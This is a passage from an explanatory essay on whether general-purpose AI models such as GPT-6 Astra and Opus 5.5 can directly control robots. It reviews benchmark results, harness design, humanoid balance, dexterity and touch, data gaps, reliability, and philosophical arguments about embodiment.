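Two further experiments suggest that stronger models need less help. In the first, the team added ready-made routines for picking up and placing objects. These raised the success rates of the six weakest models by up to 17.6 points and lowered those of the four strongest by up to 7.5. The routines retry a failed grasp on their own and report only whether they succeeded, so a model that could have diagnosed the failure gets no details about it. In the second, the team removed the depth sensor, the camera calibration and the object-detection software. Haiku 5.5's success rate fell from 51.6% to 10.7%, while Opus 5.5's fell by seven points. In one such run, Opus 5.5 used the first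 16 of its 44 calls to work out the wrist camera's properties from photographs it took at known arm positions.

However, general ability has several parts, and it isn't clear which of them a robot needs. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on spatial questions, planning and 182 simulated manipulation tasks. Manipulation success ranged from 9.3% to 47.8%. Qwen-Max answered the spatial questions about as well as Astra (68.9% against 69.4%) but completed only 9.3% of the manipulation tasks, against Astra's 41.8%. Opus 5.5 was the best at manipulation, although it was far behind Astra at planning. Across the ten models, manipulation success had a correlation of about 0.63 with spatial scores and 0.76 with planning scores. Ten models are too few to show whether spatial or planning ability matters more, and the time and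 step limits were not identical for every model. The results are consistent with general ability helping a lot with manipulation but not guaranteeing success.

Some evidence also comes from real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on Ember-0, a test in which the robotics company XDOF gives two-armed robots 16 physical tasks and 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) cites a social media remark by Jim Fan, who directs robotics research at NVIDIA. Fan said that his team put Astra into its existing robot framework on the day of the model's release, and that the team's benchmark scores rose to about 99% overnight. It is hard to tell how big the jump was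 without the starting scores.

These results are quite different from those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that a model's general ability poorly predicted how well it worked after engineers turned it into a VLA. One possible reason is that retraining on robot data uses the model mainly as a source of visual features, while direct control also uses its reasoning. If so, progress in general AI will improve robots mostly through direct control, or through faster policies that engineers train on the results of direct control.

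### How much the harness contributes

The choice of model mattered far more than any of the harness changes that Bagherieh and colleagues tried within AMP1. They conclude that this is true of any change to the harness, but it doesn't hold when one compares AMP1 with harnesses that other teams designed.

NVIDIA's Astranomy project used GPT-6 Astra on RoboLab-120 and scored 74.8%. According to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), that score depended on Codex, OpenAI's environment for coding agents, and Astra scored 66.3% when it generated the movements directly. The NVIDIA team also tested Opus 5.5 on 30 of the tasks, where it succeeded in 25.3% of attempts. AMP1, also using Opus 5.5, reached 84.7% on the same 30 tasks.

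Embo-Harness and SenseNova-RoboRSI, which both use Astra, provide further comparisons. Wu, Liao and colleagues (*Embo-Harness*, 2026) developed the first to find out which design choices matter. The second is the strongest agent on the public leaderboard.

| Harness | Model | RoboLab tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | GPT-6 Astra | all 120 | 57.1% |
| Astranomy | GPT-6 Astra | all 120 | 74.8% |
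| Embo-Harness | GPT-6 Astra | all 120 | 83.3% |
| Astranomy | Opus 5.5 | 30 | 25.3% |
| AMP1 | Opus 5.5 | the same 30 | 84.7% |
| AMP1 | Opus 5.5 | all 120 | 82.8% |

Opus 5.5 scores 59 points lower in Astranomy than in AMP1, a larger gap than the one between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 in AMP1. The Apple team lists three differences that could explain it. Astranomy asks the model for one small movement at a time, while AMP1 accepts a whole trajectory. Astranomy doesn't let the model run code. AMP1 also maintains a 3D model of the scene that the AI can inspect and correct. Nobody has tested these differences one by one, so it is unclear which of them lowered Opus 5.5's score so much. Small steps are also expensive. Astranomy with Astra costs $36.40 per attempt, while AMP1 with Opus 5.5 costs $1.39.

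A harness can change which model looks better. In Astranomy, Astra was far ahead of Opus 5.5, but in Huang and colleagues' manipulation tasks, Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of Astra. A low score is therefore weak evidence about a model's limits, because a better harness may soon double it. If a new model arrives with a new harness, the improvement can't all count as progress in general AI.

### Choosing the target

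Wu and colleagues started with a crude harness for Astra and changed one thing at a time, testing each version on 20 RoboLab tasks with three attempts each. The first version succeeded in 43.3% of attempts. Shorter bursts of movement raised this to 58.3%, the highest reasoning setting to 65.0%, and sharper camera images to 83.3%. Letting the model send several movements at once, such as approach, grasp and retreat, raised it to 90.0%. Adding a separate planning stage made the system slower but no better, and a list of reminders drawn from past failures made it slightly worse.

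They then asked why Astra was good at this when nobody had built it for robots. VLAs and WAMs learn from recordings what movements look like, frame by frame or joint by joint. Astra does not seem to rely on similar knowledge, because it did much worse when it had to specify movements in that detail. Its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0% when it had to give the joint angles itself, with no software to calculate them, and from 58.3% to 40.0% when it had to specify every frame of a movement instead of a target a few frames ahead.

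Astra's success seems to depend instead on how accurately it locates objects. Wu and colleagues asked it to estimate the positions of objects from images. More reasoning cut the average error from 14.1 cm to 9.1 cm, and sharper images had about the same effect. Both changes also made the robot more successful. In failed grasps, the gripper missed by 11 cm on average, about as much as the model's estimates did. They conclude that Astra succeeds mainly because it can pick the right target in space, while other software handles the movement.

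This explanation is plausible, and a result from the Apple study supports it. When a second copy of Opus 5.5 described the camera images in words and the controlling copy saw only the descriptions, the success rate fell from 75.8% to 36.8%. Small offsets, such as the gripper being 2 cm off centre, are harder to convey in a sentence than rough positions, such as the cup being left of the bowl.

The direct evidence is weaker, though. Each setting had only 60 attempts. The drop in success with joint control is too large to be chance, but asking for the final destination beat asking for short steps by just five percentage points, or three attempts. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may be bad at writing out long lists of numbers rather than at movement itself. An average error of 9 cm is also larger than the gripper's 8.5 cm opening, so a robot that acted on a single estimate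 would usually miss. Looking again must therefore account for much of the success, and good spatial perception is probably only half of the explanation.

Either way, direct control turns a problem of movement into one of perception and judgement, which AI companies are already working on for other reasons. It should work best when a task mainly requires moving carefully to a series of places, and less well when success depends on forces and contact that a camera can't detect.

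### Longer jobs, finer work and memory

EBench, a benchmark of 26 simulated household, shop and factory tasks, gives trained policies a fairer chance than the RoboLab comparison, in which they faced tasks they had never trained on. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares Astra with trained policies. At least two of them, π0.5 and another VLA, had trained on 6,600 demonstrations from the benchmark. Astra had a written description of one demonstration per task, and it saw the same camera images as the policies, without depth.

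Astra succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 41.4% for π0.5 and 49.2% and 55.3% for two WAMs. Its success rate varied widely by type of task. On short tasks it was 73.2%, higher than that of any trained policy in the comparison. On long tasks it was 27.3%, roughly what one would expect if each consisted of four short tasks in a row. On tasks that need high precision, it was 11.3%. Surprisingly, Astra did better when the robot had to drive around (56.6%) than on a fixed table (20.0%).

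A combination worked best, though not by much. Yao and colleagues let Astra hand over to the policy with the 49.2% success rate at any point, and success rose to 56.0%, at less than half the token cost per success. But Astra often chose poorly when to hand over. It used the policy for most of the work even on tasks where the policy nearly always failed, and it often dropped the object when it took back control. Wu and colleagues found the same problem. Success on their 20 tasks fell from 90.0% to 58.3% when Astra could choose between acting itself and delegating to a VLA, but rose to 96.7% when the VLA only proposed movements for Astra to amend.

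RoboMME is a benchmark of 16 simulated tasks that require memory, such as remembering which container hides the green cube after somebody has swapped the containers. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts at these tasks, or 92.1%, while humans scored 90.5%.

But the humans only picked a skill from a menu and pointed at an object, and a planner with perfect knowledge of the simulation carried it out. Astra had to choose each position of the gripper itself. The human score therefore mostly measures memory and attention. In the humans' version of the test, Astra got 77.8% at first and 92.3% after the researchers gave it more video frames and corrected some prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 31.9% with the same corrections. The researchers developed their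 system partly on the test episodes, which may have inflated the result, and 90.5% is within the margin of error. Astra is probably about as good as people at remembering what happened on a simulated table, but the study doesn't compare its handling of objects with a person's.

Two tasks produced 46 of the 63 failures. In one, the robot must push a cube the way a video demonstrated, and the episode counts as a success only if the gripper is open at the end. Astra usually pushed the cube but then reported that it was finished with the gripper still closed. In the other, the robot must press a button at the moment a moving cube reaches a target, and Astra either touched the button too early or pressed it too late. Jedlicki and colleagues describe their result as a measure of capability, not a real-time controller, because the simulator was paused during each call to the model, which took 18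 seconds on average.

### From simulators to real robots

Most of these numbers come from simulators, and nearly all are for robot arms working at a table. On the RoboLab leaderboard, NVIDIA reports that policies' rankings in simulation correlate strongly with their rankings on RoboArena, a benchmark that uses real robots. This is good evidence that a policy that beats others in the simulator will also beat them in a laboratory. But the correlation doesn't show that success rates will be the same, because every policy could do much worse on real hardware without changing the rankings.

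Results on real robots vary widely. The Apple team's 96%, on tasks it had designed itself, was higher than its score in simulation. In Wu and colleagues' trials, Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at stacking blocks and packing fruit, but in only five of ten at washing dishes and arranging flowers, where it had to hit a small tap switch or a vase opening. With their first, crude harness it had succeeded in only seven of the 20, so a better harness doubled the number of successes on a real robot too. XDOF's 41.2% is lower still, on tasks that include cloth, rope and tools. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes early physical tests in which Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice.

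These differences come mostly from the testers' choice of tasks. A robot can be off by several centimetres and still get an object into a bowl, but not into a slot. The headline figures also don't show what share of ordinary manual work a general-purpose model could do, because nobody picked the tasks to represent such work.

Testers have started to move beyond tabletop tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test in which general-purpose models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task, may keep only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A walking robot can't pause mid-stride for 20 seconds while a model generates a response, so such tests depend much more than tabletop tests on how the harness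 divides the work between the model and faster software.

### OpenAI reorganises its robotics work

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it no longer had a separate robotics team. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the robotics researchers joined the company's main research group under Mark Chen, while the applied and hardware staff moved to the larger Applied organisation under Greg Brockman. The stand OpenAI had already booked at CoRL, a leading robot-learning conference in Austin, was empty.

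OpenAI's stated reason is close to the claim that better general AI yields better robots. At the start of the year, its researchers thought the best route to capable robots was to build on video models such as Sora, which is the idea behind WAMs. The company told Shao it had since found that general-purpose models, including Astra, could be applied directly to robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the move to mean that OpenAI now regards robotics as "no longer a special problem". One of OpenAI's founders had earlier said that the company wound down a previous robotics team because robot data was too limited. With the new arrangement, OpenAI is assuming that a general model needs much less of that data.

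Financial pressure may also have contributed to the decision. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the year before to give up "side quests", and the company had since dropped Sora itself. A company under that pressure might have merged a small, expensive team into a bigger one regardless of what Astra could do, so the reorganisation adds little to the evidence from the experiments. It does show that OpenAI was willing to act on the idea, only two months after ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reported that it was recruiting robotics staff at base salaries of up to $500,000.

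OpenAI denies that it is retreating from robotics and says the change is meant to speed up the work. 钟 (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队*, reports that David Schnurr, an engineer at the company, responded on X that robotics research was continuing and that 15 robotics jobs were open. Those are a small share of the company's more than 800 openings. But OpenAI is still developing its own humanoid robot, which Altman wants to show in public in 2027.

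## What robot control still lacks: speed, touch and reliability

The humanoid that OpenAI wants to show in 2027 will have to keep its balance, unlike the table-mounted arms in most of the direct-control experiments, and it will have only a fraction of a second to correct a lean.

### How quickly a robot falls

A simple model treats the robot as a weight on a stick that pivots at the ankle. If nothing corrects it, a small initial lean $\theta_0$ grows as

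$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

where $h$ is the height of the centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For an adult-sized humanoid, $h$ is about 0.9 m and $\tau$ about 0.3 seconds. A lean of one degree therefore becomes nearly 14 degrees within a second. If the controller responds within 0.08 seconds, the lean has grown by less than 4%.

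Contact is just as demanding. Suppose a gripper moving at 10 cm per second hits a hard table, and the arm and table together have a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. The force rises by 1,000 newtons every second. A controller that checks the force 1,000 times a second can react by the time it reaches 1 newton. One that checks 20 times a second may not react until the force reaches 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg object.

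*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robotics company Galbot, tested whether Astra could make a humanoid walk. The researchers started with a system that could already walk a simulated Unitree G1 through an obstacle course, then replaced the component that plans the body's motion with Astra. In each call, Astra had to produce 1,625 numbers describing half a second of movement, including the angles and speeds of 29 joints. A fast controller then tried to follow the planned movement.

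The original planner reached the goal in 13 seconds. Astra made five attempts in a row, with notes from the earlier ones, and never reached it. The robot fell in the first attempt, and in the next three it stayed upright but went almost nowhere. Before the fifth, the researchers gave Astra a recording of a walking motion. The robot then stayed upright for the full 30 seconds and got 2.6 m closer to the goal, with 6.5 m still to go. Those 30 seconds of movement required 250 calls to the model, which averaged 39.86 seconds each and took more than two and a half hours in total. The original planner needs about 0.08 seconds per plan.

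Slowness can't explain the failure, though, because the simulator paused during every call. Astra had plenty of time and still couldn't produce movements in which the legs, posture and speed fitted together. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that Astra does much worse when it has to specify a movement frame by frame. On a real robot, the delay would be a second problem on top of that one. (This was a single series of attempts on one course, so it doesn't show how often Astra would fail elsewhere.)

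### A slow model with a fast controller

The usual reply is that a large, slow model can make the decisions while a small, fast network controls the movement. The humanoid maker Figure has worked this way since *Helix*, its 2025 system in which one network handled goals and another issued movement commands 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third layer, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. This layer has only 10 million parameters, and Figure trained it in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human motion.

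Astra controls humanoids much better with such a layer underneath. In another of Galbot's experiments, it chose walking speeds, directions and hand positions, while pretrained controllers moved the body. It beat the best of three published reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 simulated tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study by the team behind SenseNova-RoboRSI, includes a test on a real G1. Astra steered the robot using the manufacturer's walking controller and succeeded in all three attempts to turn, approach a target and stop. The difficulty of balancing is therefore a weak reason to think that general-purpose models can't run humanoids.

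Dividing the work is harder when the robot has to handle objects. The SenseNova team compared several ways of combining Astra with the VLA π0.5 on the two-arm benchmark RoboDojo.

| Arrangement | Success | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | none |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 acts unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra checks π0.5's movements one at a time | 23.6% | 7.7 |
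| Astra checks them four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra checks them two at a time and has notes from demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

The team's rule of thumb is that a million tokens cost about a dollar. The cheapest combination, a planner that gives orders to an unsupervised policy, did no better than the policy alone. Combining the two helped only when Astra checked the proposed movements, so the robot still had to wait for the slow model. Galbot got similar results on ten of the tasks. π0.5 supplied 86% of the movements, and successes rose from 13 to 24 out of 50 attempts, but token use fell by only 45%.

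A fast lower layer also can't help when the decision comes too late. The SenseNova team built a simulated apartment in which time keeps passing while the model thinks. In one run, Astra watched an egg fry and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But each decision took several seconds, and by the time the burner was off, about 90 seconds after the egg had set, the egg had charred.

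Smaller models should shorten these delays. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 400 robot actions, asking them to decide whether each had succeeded and, if not, why. Astra got the full answer right for 71% of the actions, for $26.06. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.1 Sol got 70% for $5.00. An open 30-billion-parameter model, which the researchers had trained on 12,844 actions annotated by Astra, got 68% for $0.79.

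So a much cheaper model can learn most of Astra's judgement about robot actions. This is encouraging for distillation (training a small model on a large one's output), but judging a movement is easier than choosing one. Lower prices also don't guarantee shorter delays, since providers can cut prices by serving many users at once without answering any of them sooner. Astra took about 500 times as long per plan as the original walking planner. If delays fell tenfold a year, as costs recently have, closing that gap would take almost three years. A small network that already runs 200 times a second is probably the better choice for any task that involves balance.

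### Fingers that have to let go

Turning a pen in one hand requires repeatedly lifting some fingers and putting them down elsewhere while the others hold the pen. Galbot tested this skill with simulated robot hands that were already holding an object, and compared Astra with policies trained for each task with reinforcement learning.

| Task | Astra | Task-specific policy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep turning a cylinder (share of time on target) | 0.5% | 76.9% |
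| Keep turning a block (share of time on target) | 4.4% | 63.5% |
| Move a cylinder to a target position | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Move it and turn it | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The policies had an advantage, because each had trained on its own task and could adjust its fingers more often. Astra's main problem was slowness rather than dropped objects. It held the block through all five runs but turned it too slowly, keeping a safe grip when the task required it to loosen its hold and shift its fingers.

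Astra was more useful as a supervisor. On ten other tasks with two robot hands, it scored 17 out of 100 by itself, while a version of π0.5 trained on 100 demonstrations per task scored 44. Together they scored 62, although Astra changed only 12% of the movements.

Du and colleagues examined failures one action at a time across 12 benchmarks. They had Astra write down the goal of each movement, then used a second copy of Astra to check whether the movement had achieved it. Failed grasps were the most common problem on most of the benchmarks. Three in five failed grasps happened as the gripper closed, usually because it pinched only an edge or closed just beside the object. On tasks such as inserting a connector, the main problem was alignment. Astra eventually recovered from 58% of all failures but only about a third of alignment failures, and further attempts didn't close that gap.

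Choosing the wrong object accounted for 0.2% of failed actions. However, the judge compared each movement with Astra's stated intention, so if Astra misread the task, announced the wrong object and then picked it up, the action would count as a success. The figure is therefore better evidence that Astra's arm goes to the object it has named than that Astra names the right one. The judge is also imperfect, since it initially agreed with human annotators on about 80% of the causes of failure.

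Real robots show a similar pattern. In the SenseNova team's trials, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug, on three robots. Poor camera views explain some failures at precise tasks. When a single arm held a flower above a vase, its wrist camera couldn't see the opening, and the flower ended up beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then put the flower in.

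### Brooks's argument about touch

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the factory robot Baxter, argued that the whole approach of the leading humanoid makers was wrong. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and language because engineers already had good ways to capture and prepare those signals. Speech recognition, for instance, uses methods that telephone engineers developed for transmitting voices.
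2. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch.
4. The leading humanoid companies train their robots on video of people's hands, which contains no touch.
5. So their robots won't become dexterous.

Brooks expects it to take more than ten years before anyone profitably deploys humanoids with even minimal dexterity. (He has a commercial interest here, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors' money.)

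For the third premise, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes two videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, the researchers have numbed her fingertips, and she fails to pick up several matches, fumbles with one, and takes four times as long.

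The videos support a weaker claim than the one Brooks needs. Losing touch at her fingertips made the woman slow and clumsy, but she did light the match, although she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. That slowness could be enough to keep a robot out of a factory, where taking four times as long may cost more than the robot saves.

His fourth premise is out of date, at least for Figure. The fingertips of its current robot, Figure 03, can sense a force of three grams, and Helix 02 uses those readings. Figure has released videos of the robot unscrewing a bottle cap, picking a pill out of a box and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe. The videos show that the hardware can do these tasks, but the announcement doesn't give success rates.

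Recording human touch isn't always necessary. Galbot's task-specific policies learned to turn objects in a simulator, which generates its own contacts. But skills learned in a simulator often don't carry over to a real hand.

The best test of learning from people is of Helix 2.5, a system Figure announced on September 17, 2026. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure took its robots into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and that an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, in a blind evaluation. The same system without pretraining on Index, Figure's large dataset of human activity, succeeded in 9%. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) called generalization to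 new places and objects a bigger challenge than dexterity, and Figure's result is impressive progress on generalization.

It is much weaker evidence about dexterity. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's observation that folding towels takes little force, a simple pinch and accuracy of 1 to 3 cm. Handling bedding and toys on a living-room floor is similarly undemanding. Google DeepMind's robots also seem to lack dexterity. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented a model that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips", but *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its dexterity still lagged.

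The failures with plugs and alignment support Brooks's view that touch matters and that cameras are a poor substitute for it. His conclusion that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity is harder to defend, because humanoid makers have started to add the missing touch sensors.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at that time contained about one year of recordings, which had taken somewhat less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots would take about 100,000 years.

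Goldberg doesn't expect simulation or online video to fill the gap soon. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that are hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat images is very difficult.

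The collection rate has risen sharply since then. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Index, adding about 35 minutes of human experience every second. That is 2,100 years of recordings per year. At that rate, Figure would collect 100,000 years' worth in about 48 years, or in about five if the rate doubled every year.

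These recordings show people and don't contain a robot's motor commands, so they fall outside Goldberg's count. But the jump from 9% to 56% suggests that a robot can learn a lot from them. It also now looks doubtful that robots need as much data as language models. Astra and Opus 5.5 can put objects in bowls without any demonstrations, presumably because their general training already covers most of what the task requires.

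Goldberg's point still holds for tasks that involve physical contact. Large models do worst when a task depends on information that text and images capture least, such as how a plug feels as it catches on the edge of a socket. He proposes to collect such data by having robots do narrow jobs, using conventional engineering wherever learned policies aren't good enough. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages.

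### Forty failures a day

In September 2026, Astra outscored all 40 public policies on RoboDojo, but it succeeded in only 22.48% of attempts on average. The best of the policies scored 19.34%. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 2,100 simulated attempts. Astra's results varied widely by task. It succeeded in half of its attempts to align blocks, which none of the policies ever did, but scored only 4% on precision tasks. It never completed a mahjong task at which the best policy succeeded 90% of the time.

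The average soon rose. In October, the SenseNova team reached 81.9% with Astra, and the Apple team reached a similar figure with Opus 5.5 after practice. The SenseNova team gave Astra notes from demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps, so that it could correct its mistakes. Attempts took more than three hours on average.

Extra attempts are much riskier on real hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robots, but had to stop because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the SenseNova team's trials, repeated grasping heated a robot hand to 62 °C, and an overheated torso ended both attempts at another task. When an arm hit something too hard, its safety system usually ended the trial.

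The best real-world result so far is the Apple team's 96%, which sounds high. But suppose a production line needs $N = 1{,}000$ operations a day and each succeeds with probability $p = 0.96$. The expected number of failures is

$$N(1-p) = 1{,}000 \times 0.04 = 40$$

If a worker needs five minutes to deal with each failure, that takes more than three hours a day. To get down to one failure a day, the line needs a success rate of 99.9%. The 96% already includes attempts in which the robot fumbled and recovered, so letting it try again isn't an additional remedy. The robot is also slow. Successful attempts took 280 seconds on average, and at that speed the line would need four arms working around the clock.

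A short trial can't show that a robot is reliable enough. With 104 successes in 108 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%, or about 14 to 91 failures a day. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, testers would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure.

A robot also has to detect its own failures. In one simulated task, Astra treated a mug as hung on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table. In 9.5% of the grasp failures that Du and colleagues analysed, Astra had lost the object and kept moving with an empty gripper. In the simulated apartment, Astra opened a refrigerator to put away milk and left the door open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit. A test that checks only where the milk and fruit end up would miss that mistake.

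Developers of specialised models are working on the same weaknesses. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's November model as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety. Figure's 56% in unfamiliar homes is far below what unsupervised housework would require. Its robot is also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

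How reliable a robot needs to be depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, according to Goldberg, and companies use them anyway. His figures imply that each machine sorts roughly 500 packages an hour, so its success rate is probably a little over 99%. A worker can pick up a dropped parcel in seconds. The same error rate would be unacceptable for a robot that carries hot soup or fits brake parts, so robots will probably first take over jobs where mistakes do little harm, even if other jobs are easier to demonstrate.

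## Whether general intelligence needs a body

A robot that has never felt a plug catch on a socket is bad at inserting plugs. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that the lack of a body also limits thinking. This is the embodiment thesis, and people hold it in at least three strengths:

1. Intelligence is impossible without a body.
2. Intelligence may be possible without a body, but the practical way to get it is to build robots and let them learn.
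3. A body adds some abilities that text and images cannot give.

If general intelligence is impossible without a body, AGI requires robots. If a body is merely the best route to general intelligence, researchers could still reach AGI by a worse one. If a body only adds some abilities, AGI requires robots only under definitions that include those abilities.

Supporters of the thesis also disagree about what counts as a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had something close to a human body in mind. Rodney Brooks thought sensors and motors were enough. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, mainly wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves, which it might do partly from video.

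### Dreyfus on skill

Dreyfus began criticising AI when most of it consisted of hand-written rules. His main argument went roughly like this:

1. All intelligent behaviour depends on recognising patterns, such as a word in a noisy room or a promising area of a chessboard.
2. People recognise patterns through bodily skill, without checking lists of features.
3. A digital computer can only check features and follow rules.
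4. So a digital computer can't be intelligent.

Dreyfus supported the premise about bodily skill by describing how people learn to drive or dance. Beginners follow rules slowly and awkwardly. Later they stop, and Dreyfus thought this was because the body had acquired a more flexible readiness to respond to the whole situation, not because the rules had become unconscious. He believed perception works the same way. To feel silk, a person has to move a hand in a certain way and expect certain sensations. Someone who expects water and gets a mouthful of milk tastes neither at first, because the wrong expectation leaves the sensation without order.

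The argument fails because its premise about computers is false. Neural networks can learn to recognise patterns from examples, without a body and without anyone giving them a list of features. Dreyfus wrote that no one knew how to begin making a machine that could take dictation from any speaker. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun recalls that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech, practically every phone's speech recognition used a neural network.

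Dreyfus was right about hand-written rules, though. They never worked well for recognizing speech or faces, and the methods that replaced them are closer to what he described. In a language model, for example, the representation of each word depends on the words around it. But he was wrong to think that only a body could provide that kind of context.

Dreyfus also argued, in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, that a computer with no concept of giving, needing or wanting "would be even less intelligent than a calculating idiot". He doubted that programmers could ever spell out such concepts, because they are bound up with the rest of human life. Language models avoided that problem by learning from text how people talk about needs. Whether a model can understand hunger without ever being hungry is a fair question, but the answer makes little difference if AGI means the ability to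 do cognitive work. His later book *Mind Over Machine* (1986) argues that human-like intelligence would take a body and a society more or less like ours. That may well be true, but a system could do a person's job without human-like intelligence.

Some neuroscientists recently made a related argument, reported by USC Chan, a division of the University of Southern California, that AI needs a stronger sense of "internal embodiment", which would take account of things like uncertainty and limited resources. They expect this to make AI more willing to hold back an answer or look for more information instead of guessing. They don't think it requires copying human biology, so their argument is a reason for engineers to change how they design AI without waiting for robots.

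### Brooks's robots without maps

Brooks's more recent argument about touch concerned only dexterity, but he made a much broader claim in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), when he was building mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, which means the system needs sensors and actuators, not just typed input and output. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. He therefore thought a robot should look at the world again instead of relying on an internal description.

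His first robot, Allen, worked in layers. The lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance:

$$\mathbf{F} = -\sum_i \frac{k}{d_i^2}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance to the obstacle that produced echo $i$, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}_i$ is the direction towards it and $k$ is a constant. If the total push $\mathbf{F}$ was strong enough, Allen moved in that direction. A second layer made it wander in a new random direction every ten seconds or so, and a third steered it towards distant places. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurry away, although it had no map or plan.

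Like Moravec, Brooks appealed to evolution. Life took about three billion years to get from single cells to fish, while writing is less than 5,000 years old. He concluded that language and reasoning must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

Brooks also considered the objection that, because evolution moved quickly once symbols appeared, AI researchers could perhaps start with symbols and skip the earlier stages. He replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a reasonable answer in 1990, when programmers wrote the symbols by hand. It is much weaker now that general-purpose models, which learned mostly from text and images, outperform policies trained on robot data at many tabletop tasks.

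The following year, *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) made embodiment one of two cornerstones of Brooks's approach. The other was "situatedness", which means that a robot deals directly with its current surroundings instead of with a description of them. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed that agents could work in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and easier. The reply has held up better than Brooks's papers on the practical route, because AI agents became good at programming, where they can run code and see the result within seconds, before they could do much with a robot.

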